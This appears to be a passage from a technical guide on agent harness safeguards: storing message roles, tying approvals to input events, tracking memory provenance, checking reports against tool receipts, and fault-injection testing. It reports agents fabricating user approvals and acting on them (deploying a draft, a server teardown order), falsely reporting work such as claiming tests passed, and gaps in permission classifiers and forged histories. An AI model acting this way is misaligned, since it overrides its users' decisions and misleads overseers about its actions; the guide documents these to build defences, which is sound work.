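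### The documented cases

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) recounts asking Claude Code in late January 2026 to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos. Claude found five, then wrote itself the instruction "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos and, when challenged, insisted that Dwyer had given the instruction.

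*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a follow-up in April, collects similar reports from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to shut down a GPU server, and attributed it to the user. In another, Claude asked whether it should commit its progress and took its own question as approval.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents left alone to monitor training runs. Between checks, Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message beginning "Human:" and obeyed it, in some cases by changing how it monitored the run. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

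A reply to the post describes a case from the end of March. Claude asked whether to commit some code, then received a notice that a background task had finished. Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" and started work. The user interrupted and said they had not typed that. The notice arrived where the user's answer would normally appear, which may have made an answer the most likely continuation.

The coding tool Cursor had a similar incident on 27 May 2026, which a user reported on its forum in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The agent, running on Opus 4.7, offered options A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared, with a timestamp and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's query. The user had not sent it, but the agent responded as though they had.

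These are individual reports, most backed by screenshots, and nobody has measured how often this happens. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not for months. Users are also more likely to notice an invented instruction to publish or delete something than one to keep going.

### Model or harness

Dwyer at first thought the harness was labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so sure about who had spoken. After the April article spread, readers pointed out the same confusion in other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, often in conversations near the context window limit. A labelling bug in Claude Code can't explain those cases.

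Developers' statements point to both causes. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The harness sometimes prompted the model to continue a response as if it had been interrupted, when it was complete. The model also repeated the tags that structure its prompt, and because Cursor did not *escape* them (rewrite them so that software treats them as plain characters), they could look like a real user message. The staff later said that newer versions had made the false continuations much less common, but they were still tracking the fake user messages.

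Anthropic's release notes also describe a fault of each kind. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed an error in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. These messages could even approve a pending action in auto mode, where a classifier decides on most permissions in place of the user. The fault was entirely in the harness. In July, Anthropic added a statement to background task notices that no human input has occurred, to keep the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The model had generated these approvals itself, and the fix is only a textual safeguard.

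A builder can tell the two faults apart by checking the request the harness sent to the model. If the false words are in a user message, the harness put them there. If they are in an assistant message, the model wrote them and then treated them as the user's. A screenshot often isn't enough to tell, because it shows what the interface displayed and not the role stored with the message.

### Stopping at the marker and storing the role

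The first remedy is to stop generation at every role marker. Model providers normally do this for their own special tokens, but a builder who runs an open-weight model must make sure the software does it. The builder can also set *stop sequences*, which are strings that end generation when the model writes them. These can include plain-text imitations of role markers, such as "Human:" at the start of a line. The harness then discards the imitation and waits for a real message or the next scheduled check. This would have cut off the invented messages in the monitoring loops. It would also interrupt an agent legitimately writing an interview transcript, and it would miss an instruction with no prefix, such as the one to deploy Dwyer's draft.

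The harness therefore also needs its own record of who wrote each message, stored outside the text. It sets the role when a message arrives, based on the channel that delivered it, and never works out the role later by searching the text for role markers. When it builds the prompt, it escapes any role markers inside a message.

This record should distinguish a person from another agent, a scheduler and the harness itself, rather than label them all "user". When one agent delegates work to another, the second receives the first's instructions as a user message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that every delegated task then looks fully authorised, so Claude Code checks the task before handing it over.

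The harness's own notices shouldn't look like user messages either. LiteLLM, whose software relays requests to model providers, reports that on 28 May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 became the first Claude model to accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. The harness can use one to report that a task has finished without taking up the user's turn. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns against putting tool output or web text in these messages, because the model would treat it as an instruction from the operator.

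A message's role doesn't always show who wrote it. For most models that support it, Anthropic recommends using a system message to pass on what the user typed while the agent was working. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it recommends a separate block in a user message, because these models may ignore a system message that follows a tool result. A gate that needs to know what the user said should read the harness's record of the user's words, which doesn't depend on how the prompt presents them.

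### Approvals that the model cannot write

Even with correct roles, a model can misread its own text as permission. A gate avoids this problem if it never looks for permission in the text. It accepts an approval only from an *input event*, such as a key press or a click, that reaches the harness through a channel the model can't write to. The harness ties each approval to one specific action:

```
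propose(call):
    id = a new random number
    pending[id] = fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments
    show the person the tool and arguments, copied from the call

on_input(event):
    if a person produced the event and event.id is in pending:
        move pending[event.id] to approved

execute(call, id):
    if id is not in approved:                        BLOCK
    if approved[id] is not the call's fingerprint:   BLOCK
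    remove approved[id]
    run the call
```

If the model writes "Yes, please commit", nothing enters `approved`, and the commit doesn't run. The harness shows the user the call itself because the model's description might not match it. Otherwise the user could agree to "tidy up the old files" and unknowingly approve deleting a whole folder. The code removes the approval before running the call, so a crash halfway through can't leave the approval available to be reused.

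An agent with a shell or control of the screen might be able to press the approval button itself. The approval then has to come through something the agent can't control, such as the person's phone.

Other software can also intervene between the person and the gate. In Claude Code, a hook that ran after the tool for asking the user questions could replace the user's answer before Claude read it. Anthropic ended this in November 2026 for cloud sessions of Cowork, another of its agent products. According to Anthropic's documentation, separate controls let a session deliver, hold or refuse each message it receives from other Claude sessions.

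When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to produce an input event, so any action that needs approval has to fail or wait. Claude Code has a setting, also new in November 2026, that denies calls that would otherwise wait for an answer, so the agent can continue its other work.

### Why one approval should cover one action

The fingerprint prevents consent to one action from being used for another. Experience with Claude Code's auto mode shows how easily consent can be reused this way. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that the user has already agreed to something.

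The classifier still let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. A fingerprint avoids this judgement because the person approves the force-push itself.

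Requiring users to approve actions themselves leads to more prompts, and people stop reading them. Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that auto mode matched or outperformed human approval in red-teaming, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, but it is consistent with the 93% acceptance rate. An input event proves that a person pressed a key, but they may not have understood the action. Builders do better to save approvals for the few actions that are hard to undo, and to show each action in full. Since October 2026, Claude Code has not let users approve a recently blocked call from its permissions screen unless they can read the whole call there.

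### The fact store in NOMOS

Customers talking to an airline's agent usually consent by typing "yes" rather than pressing a button. NOMOS, the system that compiles written policies into gates, handles this with a *fact store*, which holds everything the gate may rely on. Yu and colleagues write that only fields from real tool results and the user's own turns can enter the store. If the agent writes that the customer has approved a transfer, that statement doesn't enter the store, so the gate's decision doesn't change.

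This protection works only if the harness identifies user turns by the channel they came through. If it searched the transcript for "Human:" instead, it would store user turns written by the model along with the real ones.

NOMOS uses up a confirmation when it lets the call through, even if the tool then fails. It therefore blocked the airline booking that the agent retried after a formatting error.

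Blocking that retry prevents bookings the customer never approved. Suppose a customer says "yes" to a 9 a.m. flight for $240, the booking fails, and the agent tries again. The second call might differ only in how it writes the date, or it might book a noon flight for $310 because the first one has sold out. The customer agreed only to the first call. If the "yes" remained valid, it would cover both versions of the retry and any further attempts. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent retrying on its own can drift arbitrarily far from what the user approved. Reusing the "yes" after a timeout could also result in the customer being charged twice for the same flight.

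A builder could allow harmless retries by storing the approved flight, passengers and price in a standard form. If the tool reports a definite failure and the new call has the same values, the harness can let it through without asking the user again. If any value has changed, the harness needs to get the user's consent again.

Storing these values would also guard against a user's confirmation of one change being used to approve another. The airline rule that Yu and colleagues print covers six tools and requires only that the user has confirmed, without specifying which change. The code that evaluates this condition isn't public, so it is unclear whether a "yes" to an extra bag could let through a cancellation.

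The store also trusts every structured field that a tool returns. Under the banking rules that Yu and colleagues compiled, an agent may pay anyone who appears in the account's transaction history. An attacker could therefore become a permitted recipient by sending the account a small payment. The attacks in their benchmark couldn't create transactions, so the experiments don't measure this risk. Similarly, if the agent saved a guessed account number to an address book, the number could enter the store when a tool returned it.

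### When a guess comes back as a memory

Many agents keep a long-term memory, a database of notes that the harness adds to later prompts. In *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, חן (2026) traces how a wrong answer got into one such memory. On 17 April 2026, חן asked a personal agent about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced ten days earlier. The local model had timed out, so the question went to Claude Sonnet, which confidently answered that Mythos was folklore and not a real model.

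A summarising step then extracted several statements from the conversation and saved them with the category "fact". One was that Mythos was not a real AI model. Four days later, in a new session, the agent gave the same false answer and used its own stored "fact" as support. When the author challenged it, the agent listed the saved rows.

The local model was also supposed to check claims before the agent saved them. Because that model was down, the check failed open and the agent stored the claims unchecked. The database's source column contained "summary" for these rows, which was enough information to distrust them, but nothing used it.

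One reader of the post suggested a required field that marks each memory as verified, as user input or as a model's assertion. This works only if the harness fills in the field, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer could mark it as verified. The harness knows which channel the content came through and can apply fixed rules when it saves a memory:

| What the agent saves | Source that the harness records | What it may support later |
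|---|---|---|
| A field from a tool result | The tool, the call and the time | A claim about that record, until the data is too old |
| The user's own words | The user's message | A claim about what the user said or wants |
| A conclusion or summary by the model | The model, unverified | Background for further work, but no action that needs evidence |
| Anything without a known source | Unknown | Nothing until someone traces it |

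An unverified memory can be treated as fact only after a separate source, such as a tool result or a person, confirms it. One reader argued that the model's confidence must not count as confirmation, since the denial about Mythos was stored because it sounded certain. Confidence can at most help decide which memories to check first. A second model's agreement is also weak evidence, because models with similar training data may have the same gaps in their knowledge.

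The harness also has to include a memory's source when it puts the memory into a prompt. If it pastes in only the sentence "Claude Mythos is not a real AI model", the model can't tell that an earlier model made it up. The model may ignore the source even when the prompt includes it, so the gate should check the stored source before any action that depends on the memory.

Summaries of the current conversation should be treated the same way. Harnesses condense long conversations to save space, sometimes without the user asking. For instance, Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor summarises conversations of more than 200,000 tokens when the user leaves them idle. If the model writes in a summary that the user approved a deployment, those are still the model's words, even if they are true. The harness should keep the approval itself in its own store, so that nothing in a summary can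 create, extend or revive it.

### Loading old messages

These records help only if no one else can rewrite them. An agent that resumes a conversation loads its message history and normally trusts it, including the tool calls and results. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that a forged tool result in this history can misrepresent what a tool returned and steer the agent's next step.

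In the toolkit's Python version, a forged tool call can do more damage. If the last message in the history contains a tool call, the agent runs it without calling the model first, so whoever wrote that message chooses the tool and its arguments. A gate directly before execution could still stop the call, but a check on the model's output would miss it.

Strands Agents provides code that strips tool calls from the end of a history. The code has to repeat this until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can leave another tool call at the end. This prevents those calls from executing immediately, but forged results and false instructions earlier in the history still reach the model.

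The reliable fix is for the application to load history only from storage that it alone can write to. In a web chat, for example, the browser should send the new message and a conversation number, and the server should fetch the earlier messages. If the browser sends the whole conversation each time, the user can edit the recorded tool results.

The agent should not be able to write to this storage either. Claude Code saves its transcripts as files on the user's computer, where an agent with a shell might change them. Its July 2026 release added a rule to auto mode that blocks tampering with these files. Without such protection, an agent could write an approval into its own history and see it labelled as the user's when the session resumes.

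## Checking the agent's report against what its tools returned

An agent usually ends a task by reporting what it found or did. By then the harness has a record of every tool call and result, so it can check the report against that record before a person or another program relies on the report.

Many reports would fail a check against the tool results. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares some claims of this kind with the session logs. One agent wrote "All tests pass." after searching the test files without running any of them. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but its log contained no command that creates one.

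### Checking the values in an answer

The supervising model that Kaynar and colleagues tested acts during the run, once an error has appeared. Kaynar and colleagues combined it with a check on the final answer, which works roughly like this:

```
check_answer(task, answer, tool_results):

1. Extract the main values that the answer asserts.
   If there are none:                    ask the agent to restate its result
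2. If the task asks for a sum, average or count:
      recompute it from the retrieved rows
      if the two differ:                 VETO
      if they match:                     go to step 4
3. If none of the values appears
   in any tool result:                   VETO
4. Ask a model whether the answer addresses
   a different question from the task.
   If it does:                           VETO
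   Otherwise:                            ACCEPT
```

Step 1 stops an agent from passing with an answer too vague to check. Step 2 comes before step 3 because a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool result, so searching for it would find nothing. Step 3 catches made-up answers. For example, *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent for power-grid studies. When asked how much capacity a connection point could take, DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without calling the tool that calculates it. The verified limit was 3.9 MW.

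After a veto, the agent receives a description of what to correct and can resubmit once, so a correct answer isn't necessarily lost if the veto was mistaken. The code-only version leaves out step 4.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Code-only answer check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full answer check | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

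The answer check may not account for all of these large gains. The supervising model seems to have remained active in both versions, and Kaynar and colleagues report no runs with the answer check alone. Results also varied by agent. With the full monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

Errors in the check caused some of the lost answers. When a task asked for a value derived from a total, such as a converted total, step 2 sometimes computed the wrong quantity and rejected a correct answer.

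### Asking a model to spot fabrication

In an early version of the monitor, a model decided whether the agent's answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model could not look up the true answer, so it had to judge how plausible the agent's answer seemed. Plausibility is a poor guide after a tool failure, because a correct answer found by another route may look as suspicious as an invented one.

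The final version gives the model a much narrower job. The model's prompt states that the numbers have already passed a check, and instructs it not to judge fabrication or arithmetic and never to veto an honest report of missing data.

Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and looks for evidence for each in the session's records, guided by a list of common reporting errors. On 419 reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, a score that accounts for missed cases and false alarms and is averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. A detector like this can assess claims that code can't parse, such as an explanation of why a bug occurred, but it still depends on what the records contain.

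### A wrong total made of real numbers

The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue had received only half the rows of a table. The true total was $48,750. The amounts below are invented so that they add up to those two totals.

| Row | Amount | Did the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | Yes |
| 2 | $11,500 | Yes |
| 3 | $8,500 | Yes |
| 4 | $7,250 | No |
| 5 | $5,500 | No |
| 6 | $4,000 | No |

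The check extracts 32,000 from the answer and recomputes the same sum from the retrieved rows (12,000 + 11,500 + 8,500 = 32,000). The answer also addresses the right question, so it passes step 4. The false total passes the whole check because every number is grounded and no step tests the claim that the total covers all rows.

This weakness shows in the results on partial data, where the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The code-only version did not reduce it, with a rate of 40.7%.

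A model that checks the report can also miss errors when the tool output leaves something out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)", even for a year with 4,772 matches. Jeffries wrote false answers based on omissions like this one, such as that the archive held exactly 20 documents from that year, and asked three models whether the tool output supported them. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements. When the output stated the missing limits or marked estimates as estimates, they rejected the same answers in all 90.

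The reversal occurred with three kinds of missing information: how much the tool had searched, how many results it had left out, and which values were estimates. A fourth fix, labelling document numbers so they wouldn't be mistaken for scan numbers, made little difference. In a separate test, Jeffries asked the models whether answers were correct rather than whether they were supported. The models still accepted 90 of 92 answers, but accepted none once they were also given the missing facts.

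So the missing information has to come from an earlier step, where a result contract can check whether the data is complete. If a builder passes labelled partial data to the model, the harness should keep the label and reject any total, count or "none found" based on that data.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Step 3 vetoes an answer only if none of its main values appears in a tool result, so an answer with one real balance and two invented ones passes. A stricter rule would require every value to appear in a tool result, but that still wouldn't show that the agent put each value in the right place.

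Checking an agent's report against its tool outputs matters most when the agent has produced a lot of data. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the value somewhere in the output accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

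Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker, which uses no model, also scores how well the words around a number identify its source, and compares that score with the scores of nearby decoy values. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about 23% of the numbers it examined, and of the rest, 57% were traceable in one sample and 72% in another. A harness that deleted every uncertified number would therefore mostly delete traceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person, which is reasonable for a research paper, but an agent that sends hundreds of short reports a day would produce too many for a person to check.

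An agent's report is easier to match to tool results if the agent names its sources as it writes. In *TRACER* (2026), by Yu, Jia and colleagues, a model gives each sentence of its answer a record of the tool call and the quoted evidence behind it. Ordinary code can then check that the call took place and that its result contains the evidence. Deciding whether the evidence supports the sentence still takes judgement, unless the sentence only repeats a value.

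### Comparing a check with chance

A check that withholds answers reduces the number of wrong answers that reach the user, even if it picks them at random. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that random withholding lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision". A check should therefore be compared with one that withholds the same share of answers at random.

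Gurram's runtime monitor shows how much difference this makes. It stops the agent at its second tool or validation error, and withholds any final answer that contains a number found in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini on 600 tasks, it withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. That looks like a great success until one works out what chance would have done:

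```
wrong answers without the monitor             55.8%
share of tasks still answered                 100% − 33.5% = 66.5%
expected if the monitor withheld at random    55.8% × 0.665 = 37.1%
observed with the monitor                     32.8%
```

Nearly 19 points of the 23-point fall came from answering fewer questions, and only about four from choosing the right answers to withhold. On the three open-weight models Gurram tested, the monitor did no better than withholding answers at random. On Qwen2.5-7B it did clearly worse, leaving wrong answers on 31.3% of tasks, where random withholding would have left them on 24.7%.

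Even the four points are doubtful. The original scoring counted an answer as right if it shared certain words with a stored description of the task. Gurram rescored 475 of the GPT-4o-mini tasks with a validator that checks the tools called, their arguments, any changes made and the values reported. The monitor had withheld the agent's answers to 186 of these tasks. In the run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 expected from 186 tasks chosen at random. Variation between runs of the same model accounts for part of this shortfall, but no evidence remains that the monitor selected wrong answers.

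The rule about numbers caused most of the mistaken abstentions. Only 24% of the 62 answers it withheld were wrong under the original scoring, well below the base rate of 56%. This was partly because it treated the "3." at the start of a list item as a reported number and broke dates such as 2026-04-17 into pieces. The rule about repeated errors did much better, as 85% of the 139 answers it withheld were wrong.

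A better number rule would identify dates, times, prices and list markers before comparing numbers, and would allow for unit conversions and simple averages. Gurram's validator does much of this. The rule also needs to handle runs without any tool results. Gurram's monitor couldn't detect fabrication in those runs because it had nothing to compare the answer with. But if the task needs a tool, a reported value with no tool result to support it is enough reason to hold the answer back.

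Unlike Gurram's monitor, the one by Kaynar and colleagues raised the share of correct answers, which withholding can't do. But they didn't compare it with vetoes issued at random, so some of the improvement may come simply from giving the agent a second attempt.

### Matching claimed actions to receipts

A report that says "I've emailed the invoice" may contain no number to look up. The evidence for it is a receipt, the signed record of a tool call. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes software that compares such claims with receipts before the user sees the reply:

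1. A separate process between the agent and its tools signs a receipt for every call. The receipt records whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded.
2. When the agent has written its reply, the software sets aside text that claims nothing, such as negations, conditionals, quotations and code.
3. A small language model, which needs no graphics card, looks for claims of a completed action in the remaining text.
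4. Ordinary code looks for a receipt of a successful call that matches the type of action, the number of actions and any file, address or other target named in the claim.
5. If there is no such receipt, the software marks the claim and asks the agent to try again.

Rejected and failed calls also produce receipts, but those receipts can't support a claim that the action succeeded. If an agent tries to send the invoice and gets an error, it can't pass the check by citing the receipt from that attempt.

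On 250 test replies, the software flagged 118 of the 122 unsupported ones and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 128, so it was right 93.2% of the time. Without the receipts, its accuracy fell to 84.8%. In a harder test with 60 replies from agents using live tools, it flagged 25 of the 26 unsupported replies but also 13 of the 34 supported ones. Its accuracy in this test was 76.67%, compared with 80.0% for Mistral NeMo, a general-purpose model given the list of executed calls. That difference could be due to chance.

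Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each leads only to a retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. That is reasonable for an agent that sends payments. Six of the 13 false alarms involved unregistered tool names, which a builder can fix by registering them. But the other seven were sentences like "attempted X, but failed", in which the agent accurately reported a failure. The software should be able to recognise such reports before anyone lets it block replies, because an agent might leave out the failure in order to pass the check.

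The approach also requires every tool to go through the signing process. An agent with direct shell access can delete a file without leaving a receipt, and its truthful report of the deletion would then look false. The software checks only claims about actions. The email agent's alert described only the contents of a message, so it would probably have passed.

### Sending data past the model

When a report is mostly data, the harness can avoid much of this checking by not letting the model retype the data. Models make mistakes when they copy, even from complete and correct results. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hoang measured these mistakes in a travel agent that turned flight data into tables for its users. When the model rewrote the data as Markdown or JSON, 11% to 13% of the cells were corrupted, with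 wrong times, shortened airline names or missing rows. An output schema didn't help because it checks only the form of the data.

The alternative is a *side channel*, which carries the tool's records straight to the user's screen while the model writes only the accompanying text. The study reports 100% fidelity for this method, but that follows from the design, because the model never touches the records. The side channel was also 3.8 times faster than Markdown.

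Follow-up questions are harder, because the user may ask for "only afternoon departures" or "the cheapest three". A second study, Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, compared two ways of answering them. In one, the model read all the flights and wrote out a new table each time. In the other, the harness kept the flights, the model translated each request into filter settings, and ordinary code applied them:

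```
user:      "Only afternoon departures"
model:     filter(departure_from="12:00", departure_to="17:59")
harness:   applies the filter to the stored flights
           sends the matching rows to the screen
           tells the model how many rows matched
```

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the side channel gave a fully correct table in 92.3% of 339 turns, and the rewriting model did so in 45.7%. One missing row makes the whole table wrong. Users of a flight search would probably want scoring this strict, because they can't book a flight that the table leaves out.

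The model's accuracy depended mostly on the size of the table. Hoang gave the model the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the same data and asked the same question each time. Correct answers fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100, while the side channel stayed at 100%. Errors also carried over from one turn to the next in the longer conversations. In one, the model showed only 55 of 74 flights, then applied the next filter to that shortened table.

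A stronger model helps but doesn't remove the problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rewriting method reached 72.0%, still well below the side channel on the cheaper model. These models are now old, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted 25% of a document's content on average over long editing tasks.

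The side channel doesn't prevent every error. Of its 26 failures in the 339 turns, 22 came from wrong filter settings, which produce real flights that don't match the request. Showing the filter above the table would let the user spot the mistake. A side channel also passes on incomplete results unchanged, so the result contract still has to check the data first. The model's accompanying text can contradict the table unless the harness also fills in the numbers in the text. For example, the model can write "I found {count} flights" and the harness can insert the count.

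The same method works for reports in prose. The email agent's harness could have copied the sender and subject from the mailbox into every Telegram message, above the model's summary. The author would then have read a prompt injection warning directly below the subject line of a conference registration.

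## Testing the safeguards

Any of the checks described so far can let invented data through or block sound work, so tests need good inputs as well as bad ones.

### Building a fault suite

A fault suite starts from a question with a known answer. Suppose a customer of the shop has three orders, for $40, $25 and $35, and a user asks the agent for the total, which is $100. The builder writes one test case for each way the order tool can fail, and adds control cases in which the tool returns valid data.

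| Case | What the tool returns | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An error status and "service unavailable" | The agent reports that the lookup failed |
| Broken empty result | "ok" and an empty list | The same; "no orders" is a fabrication |
| Cut-off result | "ok" and the first two orders | The agent fetches the third or reports a gap; "$65" is a fabrication |
| Corrupted value | "ok" and three orders, one for `#Zx!!` | The agent reports an unreadable amount |
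| Stale value | "ok" and last month's copy, which totals $95 | The agent does not give $95 as the current total |
| Control: good data | "ok" and all three orders | $100 |
| Control: harmless change | The same, with a field that the schema doesn't mention | $100 |
| Control: truly empty | "ok" and an empty list, for a customer who never ordered | "No orders" |
| Control: old on purpose | Last month's copy, when the user asks about last month | $95 |

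Most of the controls closely resemble one of the faults, so a safeguard can't do well by being uniformly strict or lenient. Liu and colleagues built the task pairs in AgentAbstain on the same principle, and an agent that chose at random would get at most a quarter of the pairs right.

An empty result caused by a fault may be identical to a genuine one, so a contract has to send another query to tell them apart. In a test, that query should meet the same fault as the first. If the builder only replaces the text of one response, a follow-up count reaches a healthy database and immediately reveals the fault, whereas in a real outage the count might also come back as zero. Breaking the tool itself, for instance by disconnecting its database, is a better test.

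The test also has to introduce the fault before the contract runs and before the harness shortens anything. Otherwise it skips the code it is meant to check. At least one control should be long enough for the harness to shorten, because the email agent's trouble began when the harness made a bad preview of a good result.

Kaynar and colleagues specify each fault by a tool name and, where needed, part of the call's arguments. The fault affects the first call that matches. Timeouts, network errors and database locks clear on half of all retries, while the other faults never clear. The researchers also run every task without a fault, and they repeat each condition three times.

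*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives every eligible tool step the same chance λ of a fault. If the faults are independent, a task with n such steps has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At λ = 0.1, that is 19% for two steps and 52% for seven. This method is useful for stress tests, but the results are easier to interpret with one planned fault per run.

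A run with an injected fault tests a safeguard only if the agent could have done the task without the fault and the fault reached the agent. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects faults only into tasks that the same agent has already solved without one, and confirms from the log that each fault arrived. In 118 of the 2,100 fault-injected runs that Kaynar and colleagues carried out, the agent never made the call that the fault targeted. Counting these runs as successes would credit the safeguard with handling faults that never occurred.

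The test suite also needs values that are wrong but plausible. He et al. altered return dates, payment types and product options, and had an airline tool report success for a change it had not made. A schema validator raised no false alarms on 40 clean runs, but it also missed all 120 runs with faults.

The order of events in the log can show which safeguard is missing. Agents relied on the false report of success in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of these, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation and ignored it. In the other 84, it saw the reservation too late or not at all. A harness that reads the reservation back after every change would have shown it to the agent in time.

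Finally, the builder should try to make the safeguard fail. One test makes the gate's records unavailable and checks that the gate fails closed where it should. Another checks that the gate accepts a corrected call after rejecting the original, because a bug in one of the shop gates written by Reddy and colleagues blocked such corrections.

### Recording four outcomes

Each run, with and without the safeguard, gets one of four labels:

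- **Correct work:** the agent reached the right result, possibly by another route.
- **Honest failure:** the data was unusable and the agent said so or gave no result.
- **Fabrication:** the agent stated something that the data did not support.
- **Wrongful blocking:** the data or action was good, but the harness or the model refused it.

Labels are easier to apply consistently when there are few of them and they are tied to a known answer. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort runs by kind of behaviour, such as retry loops and drift, and the models agreed on 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when they only had to choose between correct, fabricated and honest failure.

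A single score would hide wrongful blocks, which can be more common in use than missed faults. For example, a contract might catch 90% of faults and wrongly block 5% of good results in a system where 1% of lookups fail. Out of 10,000 lookups, it would block 90 of the 100 bad results and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 85% of its blocks would be mistakes.

### Auditing each gate

Reddy and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's reference solution for each task makes the calls their gates rejected. A rejection is a *false block* if the reference solution makes the call and a *true block* if it doesn't. A gate's *precision* is the share of its rejections that are true blocks. The audit covered the four gates from the main experiment and a fifth, for basic economy bookings.

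| Gate | Rejections | True blocks | Precision | Change in success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Must read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

Taken together, the gates were right in 257 of 320 rejections, or 80%, but this combined rate doesn't show that one gate was wrong 40 times out of 42.

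Precision does not measure usefulness. The passenger gate made no mistakes, yet agents did slightly better without it, perhaps by chance. Comparing blocked calls with the reference solution also misclassifies some of them. If an agent tries to change a record it hasn't read, the gate is right to stop it, but the audit counts this as a false block when the reference solution makes the same change after reading the record. The audit also counts a block as true when the policy allows the call but the reference solution doesn't need it. A builder should read all the false blocks and a sample of the true ones.

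Precision also does not show which violations got through. To find those, Yu and colleagues checked calls against a second set of rules, written by hand. On recorded airline runs, this set agreed with all 228 of the compiled gate's refusals, but both sets wrongly forbade cabin upgrades on basic economy bookings. The researchers found the error only after a language model reviewed refusals against the full policy and they checked its objections against the transcripts. Two rule sets can agree because they reflect the same misreading of the policy, so someone who wrote neither should review a sample.

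### Finding where a gain comes from

The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on the airline tasks by 12.4 points. Reddy and colleagues split this gain by whether any gate had rejected a call in the task:

```
                  tasks   runs   successes    gain
a gate fired        26    130    18 → 43      25/130 = 19.2 points
no gate fired       24    120    56 → 62       6/120 =  5.0 points
all tasks           50    250    74 → 105     31/250 = 12.4 points

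26/50 × 19.2  +  24/50 × 5.0  =  10.0 + 2.4  =  12.4 points
```

Only the 10.0 points from the first group can credibly be attributed to the gates. The gates never intervened in the other 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for those tasks, −5.0 to +14.2 points, includes zero, so the remaining 2.4 points are probably ordinary variation between runs. If most of the gain had come from those tasks, the builder would have had to look for another cause.

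With GPT-5.2, success rose by 33.3 points on the 18 tasks where a gate fired and fell by 2.5 points on the other 32. But success fell on three of the 18, which can't be seen from the average, so the results are worth listing task by task.

A builder can use the same arithmetic to make a rough estimate of the gain in another system. If the gates would fire in only 5% of its tasks and help as much in those tasks, the overall gain would be 0.05 × 19.2, or about one point. That may still be worth having if the prevented errors are serious.

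The same run shows a much larger gain, 30.0 points, on eight tasks chosen because the targeted failure was common in them. Those results are valid, but no airline has a workload made up only of such tasks. A builder who tests a gate only on the incidents that inspired it will overstate its benefit in the same way. The headline figure should come from a representative set of tasks, fixed before anyone sees the results.

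### Replaying old sessions before deployment

Because their gate is deterministic, Yu and colleagues can test its rules on recorded sessions before switching them on:

1. Record sessions of the agent without the gate, and keep those that completed their task.
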